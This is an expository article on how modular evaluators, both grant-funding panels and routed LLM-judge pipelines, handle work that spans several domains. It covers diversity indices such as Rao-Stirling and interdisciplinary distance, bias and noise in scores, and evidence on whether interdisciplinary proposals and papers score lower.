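# How modular evaluators mishandle work that spans several domains

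## What a modular evaluator is, and what counts as hybrid work

A modular evaluator assigns work to specialist judges and combines their verdicts. A research funder runs one when it sends chemistry proposals to chemists and history proposals to historians, then ranks them all for the same budget. Companies that build AI systems run another kind, in which one program grades a model's medical answers and another grades its computer code. Both kinds suit work within one field but have trouble with hybrid work, which is any proposal, paper or answer whose quality depends on two or more domains. The evaluator may send such work to the wrong specialist, score its parts separately, or pass it even though its parts conflict.

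### Judges, rubrics and routers

A funding agency's specialist judges are people, but an AI pipeline usually uses an LLM judge. This is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which an operator instructs to score or compare another model's outputs. LLM judges are attractive because they are faster and cheaper than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result that strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

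Some LLM judges compare two answers and pick the better one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists the known weaknesses of that method: the verdict can change with the order of the answers, long answers tend to win, and models favour text they generated themselves. The alternative is to score one answer at a time against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted. The judge awards points for each criterion the answer meets.

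Models scoring with a rubric can come close to expert standard. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning with expert-written rubrics, had several models and two human experts mark the same answers to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. The two best models agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other at 0.59. This is good evidence that a model can check whether a listed item is present, but it doesn't cover items that the rubric's author never thought to list. In hybrid work, the missing item is often the one about how the parts fit together.

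A router is the person, rule or model that decides which specialist judges a piece of work. A programme officer who picks reviewers is a router. In AI the word comes from systems that choose which model should answer a question. The routers in *RouteJudge* (2026), for example, each take a query, a pool of models and a budget, and recommend one model. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) gives two examples of routers that go by subject. vLLM Semantic Router classifies the domain of a request and routes by that label, and OpenRouter's Auto Router gives each request one of about 30 task types. According to *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a large part of the benefit of routing may come from telling broad domains apart, such as mathematics and code, rather than from finer distinctions. If so, a request that belongs to two broad domains is awkward for a router, because much of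 the router's benefit comes from telling those domains apart.

### The five steps

A modular evaluator, whether human or automatic, classifies the work, assigns judges, scores the work, combines the scores and makes a decision, in that order. The table below compares a grant agency with an AI system. The grant agency is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which contains Britain's public research councils. Its procedure comes from a pilot scheme that Davé, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme*. The AI system is the set of routed judges that Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) built for *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*.

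| Step | Grant agency | Routed AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Staff check which councils' fields a proposal touches, tag it, and place it with a panel | Software places each item in a "slice", such as a difficulty level or a suspected safety failure |
| Assign | Software suggests up to ten assessors and staff choose three | General judges see every item; a specialist sees only the items in its slice |
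| Score | Each assessor gives a score from 1 to 10 | Each judge returns a verdict, such as safe or unsafe |
| Combine | The panel discusses the scores, agrees on one, and puts the proposal in a quality band | A lookup table turns the pattern of verdicts into one estimate |
| Decide | A board funds the top band first and works down until the money runs out | The operator accepts or rejects the answer on the strength of the estimate |

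A modular evaluator has to classify work before anyone has judged it properly. Zhu and colleagues explicitly require that the software be able to identify the slice before it calls the specialist, using metadata, a lightweight classifier, or disagreement among judges it has already called. A funder's staff likewise tag a proposal before any assessor has read it closely.

The fourth step needs an aggregation rule, which turns several judges' scores into one verdict. The mean is the familiar one. The minimum is stricter: scores of 9 and 3 have a mean of 6 and a minimum of 3. Zhu and colleagues learn their rule from a small set of examples with known labels. If Z is the pattern of verdicts from the panel and Y is the true label (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), the estimate for a pattern z is

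η(z) = E[Y | Z = z],

or in words, the average label among past examples that drew the same pattern. Suppose the general judge passes an answer and the safety specialist fails it, and that 3 of the 10 labelled examples with this split were in fact safe. The estimate is then 0.3. When a pattern never occurred in the labelled set, the method falls back on the average label of the whole set, whatever the judges' verdicts were. Hybrid items seem a likely source of such unfamiliar patterns, unless somebody has taken care to put enough of them among the labelled examples.

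### Why divide the work at all

The obvious reason to use separate judges is expertise, and for AI judges the case is partly empirical. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that judging mathematics means checking each logical step, judging code means working out whether it runs correctly on unusual inputs, and judging safety means reading the user's intent. Training a judge in one domain can make it worse in another. When they trained a small model to judge mathematics, its accuracy there rose from 86.6% to 96.4%, but its accuracy on safety fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. To avoid this, they trained three specialists separately and then used them to teach a single judge. That judge beat ordinary mixed training by roughly 5% in relative terms and did better than its teachers in some domains. The result supports training judges separately more than it supports keeping them separate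 in use.

Davé and colleagues count 899 outline proposals that went to assessors in the first round of the UKRI pilot. At three assessors each, that makes about 2,700 assessments, a workload far beyond what any one committee could handle.

Division also makes it clear who is responsible. Under UKRI's ordinary rules, a proposal that crosses councils must name a lead council, and at least 51% of the work must fall within that council's remit. Every proposal then has an owner, except one that splits evenly, because no council qualifies as its lead. With AI judges, the equivalent benefit is a clear record of how the work was judged. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) criticises panels in which every judge gives one overall score, because pooling those scores hides disagreements and doesn't show which criterion failed. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue for separate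 judges of factual accuracy, legality, ethics and so on, and compare relying on one general model to asking a family doctor to perform brain surgery. It is a position paper, and several of its authors work at Martian, a routing company, so it is better read as an argument for separate judges than as a test of them.

Using several small judges can also cut costs. *Who judges the judges?* cites a 2024 experiment in which a panel of small models from different families tracked human judgement better than one large judge, at a seventh of the price. Routing can save more by calling only some of the judges. On LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers that includes some designed to mislead a judge, Zhu and colleagues reached 73.3% accuracy by calling about three and a half judges per item, against 66.9% for a flat panel of all seven. They found no gain on a large set of ordinary chat comparisons, where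 their method stopped at a single judge. A specialist is worth paying for when the rest of the panel lacks its knowledge and the router can identify the items that need it.

### Multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work

Hybrid work can be multidisciplinary, with fields contributing side by side, or interdisciplinary, with fields integrated so that each shapes the result. The two kinds need different treatment. In guidance for applicants to its pilot, UKRI (2024) defines interdisciplinary research as achieving outcomes "that could not be achieved within the framework of a single discipline", a definition taken from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. It describes multidisciplinary projects as ones whose researchers work independently, in separate packages, with some disciplines absent when the team framed the question. It also warns against disciplines that look "bolted" on.

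UKRI looks for three marks of interdisciplinary work, and in slides for a webinar UKRI (2024) turned them into questions that an assessor can put to a proposal:

- Integration: what exactly is the team combining, why does the problem require it, and how will they do it?
- Co-creation: did every discipline take part from the start and help to design the research?
- Reciprocal benefit: does each contributing discipline gain something lasting? The gains need not be equal.

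In one funded project on the slides, historians and marine scientists use records from the seventeenth to the early twentieth century to work out where herring spawn. Neither group could do that alone. A common failing among rejected outlines was applying an AI tool from one field to another without developing the tool itself. UKRI classed such work as multidisciplinary.

If the parts of a project are independent, a specialist can judge each part and the evaluator loses little by adding up the results. If the parts are integrated, some of the project's quality depends on how they fit together. Bammer, who studies research integration at the Australian National University, gives an example in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* Her team studied whether it was feasible for doctors to prescribe heroin to dependent users. Police worried that such a programme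 would have a "honeypot effect", a question that was not on the agenda of any discipline involved. Other parts of the study, such as estimating the number of heroin users, were essential but might look pedestrian to a demographer. A panel of excellent specialists could miss the importance of both.

UKRI wrote its criteria for research teams, and they only partly apply to AI answers. Co-creation means little when one model writes the whole text, and no discipline stands to benefit. Integration still applies, and the test for it is whether changing one part of the answer would change what the other part should contain.

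### A driver with epilepsy

A driver with epilepsy who has had no seizures for three years asks an AI model how to come off medication and whether they may keep driving.

The medical and legal questions here affect each other. The choice about medication can change the driver's legal position and the risk to everyone else on the road, so the legal answer depends on what the medical answer recommends and when. The need to drive may also affect whether the driver wants to stop the medication at all. A judge can't call either answer correct without checking it against the other, but a modular evaluator could easily treat the two questions as separate. It could then miss an integration error, which is a mistake in how parts from different domains affect each other, though each part may be right on its own.

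Hybrid work of this sort can cause an error at every step of the evaluation:

1. Classify: the router labels the question "medical", because medication comes first, and the driving question drops out of sight.
2. Assign: the evaluator calls a medical judge and a legal judge, and neither has the knowledge to assess how the two halves interact.
3. Score: each specialist marks its own half on the assumption that the other half changes nothing, so an integration error costs no points.
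4. Combine: a mean lets a high medical score make up for a legal score that should have failed the answer.
5. Decide: the operator takes a total above the pass mark as approval of the whole answer, when no judge has assessed it as a whole.

### Bias and noise in scores

Errors like these appear in the final figures as bias and noise. Score bias is a systematic difference between the scores given and the quality of the work. Score noise is variation in scores that does not reflect quality, such as variation caused by which reviewer got the file. The distinction follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Olivier Sibony. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman described bias as the average error in judgements, and Sibony described noise as unwanted variability in them.

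Suppose a hybrid proposal deserves 7 out of 10, and that two panels of four reviewers score it.

| | Scores | Mean | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 5 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Panel B | 4, 10, 5, 9 | 7 | 0 | 2.5 |

Panel A is consistently too harsh, while panel B is right on average even though every member misses the correct score by more than a point. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, which gives 4.5 for panel A and 6.5 for panel B, so a typical score from the unbiased panel is further from the truth. Averaging the four scores removes panel B's error but leaves panel A's bias. If the agency funds everything at 7 or above and asks only one reviewer, panel A always rejects the proposal, while panel B has an even chance of accepting it. Similar variation occurs in real offices. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein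 (2021), in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, quote a study of patent applications which found that the outcome is significantly related to which examiner gets the application.

In real evaluations nobody knows the right score, so bias is hard to measure. Noise is easier to measure, but only across many judgements. Kahneman explains in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that it is a statistical phenomenon, which no one can identify in any particular judgement. Hybrid work makes noise harder to measure because specialists from different fields may disagree for good reason. If a neurologist gives the epilepsy answer 8 and a lawyer gives it 4, the gap could be noise, or both scores could be accurate because the medical half of the answer is good and the legal half is not. Asking a second neurologist and a second lawyer would help to tell which.

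## Measuring how far a piece of work spans domains

An evaluator can't assign the right judges to hybrid work until somebody notices that it is hybrid. At that stage nobody has read the work closely, so funders and AI operators need a quick signal. One option is a diversity index, a number calculated from the share of the work that falls in each field. Such an index helps pick out items that deserve a closer look, but it is too crude to use on its own to choose their judges.

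### Three formulas

Write p_i for the share of the work that belongs to field i, so that the shares add up to 1. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σ p_i²

It equals 1 when all the work is in one field and falls to 1/n when n fields have equal shares, so a low value means breadth. Many studies report 1 − H instead, under the name Simpson diversity. Entropy comes from information theory and runs the other way, from 0 for a single field up to ln n for n equal ones:

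E = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Both formulas ignore how different the fields are. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, separates diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fall among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Twenty kinds of beetle, in Stirling's example, are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Rao-Stirling diversity therefore multiplies each pair of shares by a distance d_ij, here on a scale from 0 (identical fields) to 1 (as far apart as possible):

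RS = Σ p_i p_j d_ij, summed over ordered pairs of different fields

"Ordered" means that medicine–law and law–medicine count as separate pairs. Stirling counts each pair once, which halves the values, so published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

| Split between two fields | Distance | Herfindahl | Entropy | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
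| 50/50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 80/20 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.288 |

The second Rao-Stirling value, for instance, is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9. The first row might describe a project that combines biochemistry with genetics, and the second a project that combines biology with fine art. The biochemistry project is broader than the lopsided project in the last row by Herfindahl or entropy, but narrower by Rao-Stirling. Rao-Stirling's order is more useful for choosing judges, because a geneticist can probably assess a good deal of biochemistry but not much art.

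Including distance also limits the damage from arbitrary categories. In *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, Rafols and Meyer (2009) give a distance of only 0.0354 between the journal categories for nanoscience and multidisciplinary materials science. A paper split evenly between those two has a Herfindahl index of 0.5, as if it were thoroughly mixed, but a Rao-Stirling value below 0.02. However, somebody has to choose the distances, a choice Rafols and Meyer call "inevitably value laden".

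*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) also objects that the formula has only two factors, one for disparity and one that mixes variety with balance, so it can't represent the three properties separately. A value of 0.288 could come from the 80/20 split above or from an even split between two fields 0.576 apart. The shares and distances are worth recording alongside the index.

### Interdisciplinary distance, step by step

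Grant proposals need a measure that works before any publications exist. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, devised one called interdisciplinary distance (IDD) and applied it to all 18,476 proposals that the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme received over five years. They calculated it as follows:

1. Take the applicant's field codes. Every applicant had to choose at least one of 1,238 codes and give each a percentage of the project.
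2. Arrange the codes as a tree. "Phylogeny and Comparative Analysis" is one of 12 fields in the group "Evolutionary Biology", which is one of nine groups in the division "Biological Sciences".
3. Read the distances off the tree. Codes on neighbouring twigs are close, and codes that meet only at the trunk are far apart. If the three levels counted equally, two codes in the same group would be 1/3 apart, two in the same division but different groups 2/3, and two in different divisions 1.
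4. Combine shares and distances with phylogenetic species evenness, a measure that ecologists use to compare the biodiversity of places such as conservation areas. Codes stand in for species, and percentages for how common each species is.
5. Put the result on a scale from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split between fields as distant as possible.

In its standard ecological form, with distances scaled to a maximum of 1, the measure for n codes works out as

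IDD = n/(n − 1) × Σ p_i p_j d_ij

which is Rao-Stirling with a correction for the number of codes. With two codes it simply doubles the value, so the three rows of the table become 0.20, 0.90 and 0.576. The correction has an odd side effect. If the applicant in the second row adds a third distant code at 1%, the multiplier drops from 2 to 1.5 and the score falls from 0.90 to about 0.69, although the project has hardly changed. An agency using IDD could avoid this by dropping very small shares before calculating.

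Bromham and colleagues found that proposals containing words such as "interdisciplinary" in the title or summary tended to have higher IDD, which is some evidence that it tracks what people mean by the term. IDD was almost unrelated to the number of investigators, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Counting investigators is therefore a poor way to find work that spans fields, because one person can design such a project and ten people can all work in the same field. The team used IDD mainly to show that proposals with higher scores won funding less often, but they also suggested using it to flag proposals for special treatment, such as review by people with experience across several fields.

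### Codes, references and text

IDD takes its shares from the applicants' own codes. These are available on the day of submission and cost the agency nothing, but the applicant controls them. An applicant who fears that a hybrid project will do badly can enter a 50/50 split as 80/20, which lowers its Rao-Stirling value from 0.45 to 0.288 without any change to the proposal. Someone applying to a scheme reserved for interdisciplinary work has the opposite incentive. The value also depends on the list of codes. Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, point out that one widely used classification has about 40 categories and another about 250, and that the same work may look more interdisciplinary under the finer one.

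For finished papers, analysts usually take the shares from the reference list, so if 30% of the cited works are in law, law gets 0.3. Authors can inflate the result by citing a few papers from a distant field. A less obvious problem is that some references can't be assigned to a discipline. In *Beyond citation-based metrics*, Liu and Rong (2026) assigned a discipline to about 64% of 5.7 million references from 121,194 papers. The references they retrieved but couldn't assign were mostly books, reports outside the journal system and very recent work. Leaving these out made no material difference to their overall results, but it could still distort the score of a single paper whose legal or historical half relies on books.

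Liu and Rong instead measured the text itself. They used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then averaged the embeddings of all the papers in each of 19 disciplines to get a typical embedding for that discipline. A paper's score is its average similarity to the typical embeddings of the 18 disciplines other than its own. The scores correlated at only 0.333 to 0.347 with Simpson and Rao-Stirling values calculated from references, so using text rather than references will often identify different papers as spanning disciplines.

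The text measure needs no codes or references, which makes it attractive for proposals and AI answers, but averaging over 18 disciplines is a doubtful way to find hybrid work. An abstract that combines medicine and law in depth may be close to one outside discipline and far from the other 17, while a vaguely worded abstract may be moderately close to all of them and score higher. Applicants could also raise their scores by borrowing another field's vocabulary. The two or three closest disciplines would be a better guide than the average for deciding which judges to call.

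Different formulas can give very different results on the same data. Wang and Schneider calculated 23 measures for 224 journal categories. Two versions of Rao-Stirling that differed only in how they defined distance correlated at 0.18. Nanoscience, which most people would call interdisciplinary, ranked 3rd on one measure and 209th on another. On one version of Rao-Stirling, nearly every category scored between 0.9 and 1, so a score of 0.95 on that version is unremarkable. Digital Science's *Interdisciplinary Research* likewise found that the choice of data, method and indicator could produce seriously inconsistent results.

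Wang and Schneider conclude that policy studies should stop using the current measures. That seems right for ranking universities or fields, where the score alone determines the result. Screening can tolerate more error, because a person or a second program can correct a false alarm. An agency that wants to screen should choose one measure, keep its categories and distances fixed, and base the cut-off on scores for its own past cases rather than on a threshold from another study.

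### Breadth is not integration

Every index so far depends only on which fields are present, in what proportions and how far apart they are. None has a term for how the parts of the work affect each other. A multidisciplinary project therefore gets the same score as an interdisciplinary one with the same mix of fields.

An index can also give a low score to thoroughly integrated work, because a field's share indicates little about how much the work depends on it. Bromham and colleagues borrowed their central method from evolutionary biology, and Bammer gives this as an example of interdisciplinary work by people who take a tool from another field. If they had coded the project as 95% research policy and 5% evolutionary biology, with a distance of 0.9, its Rao-Stirling value would have been 0.09. That is lower than the value for the biochemistry and genetics project in the table, even though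 the study would fail if the borrowed method were wrong.

Rafols and Meyer tried to measure integration more directly by adding a second measure, coherence. They linked the works in a paper's reference list by how many references those works shared. If the list covers several disciplines but its works are closely linked, the paper probably belongs to an established specialty that spans those disciplines. If the works are barely linked, the paper may be joining fields for the first time, or it may just be citing two literatures without connecting them. Rafols and Meyer therefore call this pattern only a potential instance of integration.

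Liu and Rong describe their text score as a direct measure of integration, but it has the same weakness, since an abstract that lists two unrelated work packages will resemble both fields. In *'Measuring' interdisciplinarity*, Rafols argues that attempts to create a universal indicator have repeatedly failed because people understand interdisciplinarity in different ways, and recommends examining where and how it develops in a particular project. For an evaluator, this means somebody has to read the flagged items and ask how each part depends on the others.

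### Flagging a hybrid query

The same formulas work on the output of an AI router. Many classifiers give each domain a probability, and these add up to 1, as shares do. Suppose a router gives the question from the driver with epilepsy 0.55 for medical and 0.45 for legal. The Herfindahl index is 0.505, entropy is 0.69 and, with a distance of 0.9, Rao-Stirling is 0.45. For a plainly medical question at 0.95 and 0.05, the figures are 0.905, 0.20 and 0.09. A router that keeps only the top label discards this difference and sends both questions to the medical judge.

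The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to call a judge for every domain with a probability of at least, say, 0.2, and mark the query as hybrid if two or more domains qualify. This works well when the domains are broad. If the list is finer, a question about one drug may be spread over neurology, pharmacology and general practice, and a rule based on probabilities or entropy will flag it as hybrid even though one doctor could judge the whole answer. A threshold on Rao-Stirling diversity avoids this because the distances between those domains are small. Liu and Rong's method offers a way to set the distance between two domains, as 1 minus the similarity between their typical embeddings.

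A more serious difficulty is that probabilities that must add up to 1 represent uncertainty about which single label is right. A split of 0.55 to 0.45 can mean that the question is about both subjects, or that it is about only one and the router can't determine which. "How long does a discharge take?" could concern a hospital or a bankruptcy, but probably not both. A multi-label classifier avoids this ambiguity by estimating a separate probability for each domain, so several can be high at once. The figures below are invented to show the difference. The first rule flags a query if both domains reach 0.2, and the second if both reach 0.7.

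| Query | One label: medical / legal | Flag? | Several labels: medical / legal | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy, medication and driving | 0.55 / 0.45 | Yes | 0.95 / 0.90 | Yes |
| "How long does a discharge take?" | 0.55 / 0.45 | Yes | 0.50 / 0.40 | No |
| The epilepsy question after a page of medical history | 0.92 / 0.08 | No | 0.97 / 0.75 | Yes |

The last row is the dangerous one, because the medical history far outweighs the single sentence about driving, and no reasonable threshold on the one-label probabilities would catch that sentence. Separate labels can catch it if the classifier was trained on examples that included questions in which the second domain took up very little of the text. The discharge question needs a request for clarification rather than two judges.

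The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a hybrid query is on average 20 times as bad as running an extra judge, it is worth flagging any query with more than a 5% chance of being hybrid, assuming that the extra judge would prevent the loss. The router reports a score rather than this probability, so to find the matching threshold, the operator has to label a sample of past queries by hand and count how many were hybrid at each level of the score.

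## Whether interdisciplinary work receives lower scores

The operator of an evaluator that has flagged a piece of hybrid work needs to know whether its score is likely to be too low. Most of the research on this concerns grant proposals and journal papers, and it gives only mixed support to the common belief that interdisciplinary work is penalized. In Australia, where specialist panels choose the winners, broad proposals won funding less often than narrow ones. Reviewers for a European scheme without such panels scored both kinds about the same. At a large physics publisher, papers on interdisciplinary topics were accepted slightly less often, but papers with interdisciplinary references were accepted slightly more often. Only a small comparison of university departments comes close to showing that an evaluation undervalued good work, and it examined journal rankings rather than reviewers.

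### Australian proposals, 2010 to 2014

Bromham and colleagues studied 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council, including rejected ones, whereas most researchers in this area have had only lists of funded projects or a few case studies. The council's Discovery Programme covers every subject except most medical research and funded roughly 15% to 20% of proposals.

The team used a logistic regression, a method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, which here was a recommendation to fund. As a function of interdisciplinary distance (IDD), the team's 0-to-1 measure of breadth, the fitted curve was

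P(funded) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × IDD))

which gives 20.5% at an IDD of 0, 17.4% at 0.5 and 14.7% at 1. The broadest proposals were about six percentage points less likely to win than the narrowest, a relative drop of 28%. Allowing for sampling error, the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) fall by between 25% and 40% over the whole range. Two proposals that differ by 0.2 in IDD differ by only about one point in their chance of success.

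Bromham and colleagues ruled out several explanations that don't involve a penalty for breadth. Fields differ in how often they win, so a broad proposal might simply have a success rate between those of its fields. Breadth would then help applicants from less successful fields as much as it hurt those from more successful ones, but nearly every field did worse as IDD rose. Leading universities win more often, so the pattern could also arise if they submitted narrower proposals. But IDD was almost the same across groups of universities, and controlling for institution changed the slope only from −0.40 to −0.39. The result also held after controlling for year, main field and number of field codes. Larger teams did slightly better, but in the fitted model it would take about 13 extra investigators to offset a move from the bottom to the top of the IDD scale.

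None of these controls measures proposal quality. The analysis used funding decisions rather than reviewers' scores, and the paper acknowledges that interdisciplinary proposals may differ in average quality from narrower ones. Researchers from different fields need time to develop a shared language, and a proposal that combines several perspectives may be less focused.

### What the Australian council did next

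The council reviewed its procedures after the study appeared, as it explained in the Australian Senate Education and Employment Committee's *Interdisciplinary projects* (2017), a written answer to a senator's question. It had added an option for applicants to mark a proposal as interdisciplinary and had begun to recruit assessors with interdisciplinary expertise. In 2017, 18.5% of marked proposals across all its schemes were funded, compared with 18.7% of all proposals. Marked proposals made up 59% of the funded projects, so the success rate for unmarked ones was about 19.0%, half a percentage point higher than for marked ones.

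These figures are compatible both with the council having fixed the problem and with no change at all. Well over half of applicants must have marked their proposals, so the label probably covers many projects of modest breadth. If marked proposals had an average IDD only 0.1 higher than the others, the 2010–2014 curve would predict a gap of about 0.6 points, close to the actual gap.

Success rates by IDD would settle the question. The Australian Research Council told the Senate that it would provide interdisciplinary data in its selection reports. However, its report on the 2025 round of Discovery Projects breaks success rates down by discipline, institution and gender, but not by interdisciplinarity. Five discipline panels still handled the applications.

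A more recent change may have disadvantaged broad projects. For the 2025 to 2027 rounds, three assessors scored a two-page outline of each project, and only shortlisted applicants could submit a full application. In the 2025 round, about 27% of the 4,147 outlines made the shortlist. The Australian Research Council's *Review of the Discovery Projects 2-step application process* (2026) concludes that two pages gave large interdisciplinary teams too little room to explain how their projects fitted together. It adds that some strong projects scored poorly as outlines but better as full applications, and won funding.

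Those projects had made the shortlist. Similar ones may have missed it, but nobody can tell how many because they never reached the second stage. The review checks for unequal outcomes by gender, institution, career stage and panel, but gives no figures by project breadth. It does identify a possible cause unrelated to reviewers' attitudes. If a project's quality lies partly in how its parts connect, even a fair reader can miss that quality when the application form is short.

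### A European scheme without disciplinary panels

The best evidence against a general penalty comes from COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology), which funds international research networks. Seeber explains in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* that COST puts all proposals in one pool instead of sorting them into disciplinary panels. Applicants name up to five research areas, which COST uses to find reviewers with matching expertise.

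Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, analysed 1,928 proposals from five calls between March 2015 and September 2017, with 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers. Unlike Bromham's team, they could look at the scores themselves. They describe the effect of a proposal's interdisciplinarity as "negligible and not significant". The result was the same across scientific fields and regardless of the reviewer's expertise, and they found no sign of "turf wars" between disciplines.

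The COST study's null result comes from about a tenth as many proposals as in Australia, so its margin of error would be roughly three times as wide. If the study had looked only at yes-or-no decisions, and the two schemes were otherwise alike, it would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as Australia's. Scores carry more information than decisions, so its real chance was probably higher. The finding is good evidence against a large penalty at COST but weaker evidence against a small one.

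Seeber suggests that panels might cause a penalty because a proposal that combines physics and chemistry has to go to one panel or the other, where it competes with proposals from the core of that discipline. This is plausible, but comparing COST with Australia can't establish it, because the two schemes differ in country, years and what they fund, and COST's reviewers may expect a network to span fields. Seeber accepts that the result may not apply to national schemes or to grants for individuals and small teams.

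The COST result weakens the argument, made by some scholars, that interdisciplinary proposals do badly because they are inherently harder to judge and reviewers dislike risk. If those factors were enough to produce a penalty, the penalty should have appeared at COST too.

### Journal papers: topics and references

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) studied a much larger sample: 128,950 papers submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics' publishing arm between 2018 and 2022. It scored each paper's interdisciplinarity in two ways, both using a version of Rao-Stirling diversity. Topic interdisciplinarity was based on the fields a classifier assigned to the title and abstract, and knowledge-base interdisciplinarity on the fields of the works in the reference list. A paper on how air pollution affects health would probably score high on topic.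 A paper on a standard materials problem that draws on biology and statistics might score high only on knowledge base.

The two measures had opposite effects. The table gives the change, in percentage points, for a paper one standard deviation above average.

| Broader than average in | Chance of acceptance | Chance that a reviewer recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| References | +0.9 | +0.7 |

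These effects are small, but they partly mask each other. Papers with broad topics tend to have broad references (the correlation is 0.56), and the table's figures come from models that included only one measure at a time. When Xiang and colleagues put both in the same model, the coefficients roughly doubled, which corresponds to about two points of acceptance in each direction.

The penalty for broad topics is three times as large in final decisions as in reviewers' recommendations. Editors make the final decision, so some of the penalty may come from them. Alternatively, basing a decision on several reviews may magnify a small shift in each.

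In a University of Michigan news article, Hindi (2025), in *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?*, quotes Romero as saying that the penalty "disappears" when a paper's topic, references and audience are aligned. As far as references go, the coefficients support something weaker. In the model that lets the two measures interact, the effect of a broader topic on the log-odds of acceptance is

−0.096 + 0.042 × R

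where R is the breadth of the references in standard deviations above average. At R = 1 the penalty is a little over half its usual size, and it reaches zero only at about R = 2.3, which few papers will match. Broad references also help a paper directly, by 0.102 per standard deviation. A paper one standard deviation above average on both measures therefore comes out at −0.096 + 0.102 + 0.042 = +0.048, slightly better than an average paper. The references make up for the broad topic, but the same paper with a narrower topic would still do better.

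A journal's audience matters more. Both kinds of breadth were associated with better outcomes in the 28 of 62 journals that the publisher lists as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, but with lower acceptance in the single-subject journals. Editors who want interdisciplinary work may judge it differently, though authors may also send those 28 journals the papers that suit them best.

The split between topics and references helps explain why earlier studies disagree. Xiang and colleagues point out that researchers who measure breadth by the fields applicants declare, as Bromham's team did, have tended to find penalties, while those who measure it by references have tended to find benefits, mostly in citations. Xiang's team also cites a study of finance papers that found the same split. Papers that fitted poorly with established fields were less likely to reach a top journal, while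 papers that cited work outside finance were more likely to.

The main weakness of the data is that many rejected papers are missing. Xiang and colleagues took the abstracts and references they needed from the public database OpenAlex, where a rejected paper usually appears only if its author published it elsewhere or posted it online. Rejected papers made up 60.5% of submissions but 45.1% of the sample. If rejected papers on broad topics were especially likely to be missing, the true penalty is larger than the estimate. The team also had no direct measure of quality, so they used the authors' previous publications and citations instead. Nearly all the journals are in the physical sciences, so the results are weak evidence about papers that combine, for example, medicine and law.

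### Researchers with grants from several councils

An evaluator can disadvantage interdisciplinary proposals without disadvantaging the people who write them. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, used records of 44,419 grants that the UK's seven research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. They counted researchers as interdisciplinary if at least two councils had funded them. They matched each one with a researcher funded by only one council who was similar in 2006–2010 on eight characteristics, including the number and size of grants, the institution's total funding, and publications and citations.

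Over the next eight years, the interdisciplinary researcher in each of the 709 pairs won an average of 0.23 more grants than the other, or about one extra grant for every four researchers. Their grants also ranked 3.35 percentile points higher in size within the same council and year. Both estimates are imprecise. The error range for the first is about 0.03 to 0.43 grants, so the advantage could be very small.

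This doesn't contradict the Australian result. Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals and so couldn't calculate success rates. At the Australian rates, a specialist who submits 10 proposals can expect about 2.1 grants, while someone who submits 16 very broad ones can expect about 2.4, despite a lower success rate. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that interdisciplinary researchers become better at attracting money, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

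The definition of an interdisciplinary researcher also limits what the study can show about hybrid work. A biologist with one grant for pure biology and another for pure engineering counts as interdisciplinary, even if neither project combined the two fields. Researchers whose interdisciplinary proposals all failed don't appear in the study.

### Journal rankings

A modular evaluator can also mark interdisciplinary work down without anyone reading it. Many universities use lists that grade journals to judge the research published in them. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2012) tested one such list, from Britain's Association of Business Schools. It compared three leading business schools with three centres for innovation studies, the study of how new technologies arise and spread.

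The innovation centres were more interdisciplinary than the business schools on several measures. But the journals at the top of the list covered a narrower set of disciplines than those lower down, so people who worked across fields had fewer outlets that would earn a high grade. The business schools accordingly scored higher on the list, but Rafols and colleagues found no support for that lead when they used citations to individual articles instead.

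The difference could affect how much money innovation centres receive. National research assessment largely determines a British department's core funding, and the business and management panel was due to assess many of these centres. Studies of the 2008 assessment found that journal grades were by far the best predictor of a department's result, although the panels didn't formally use them.

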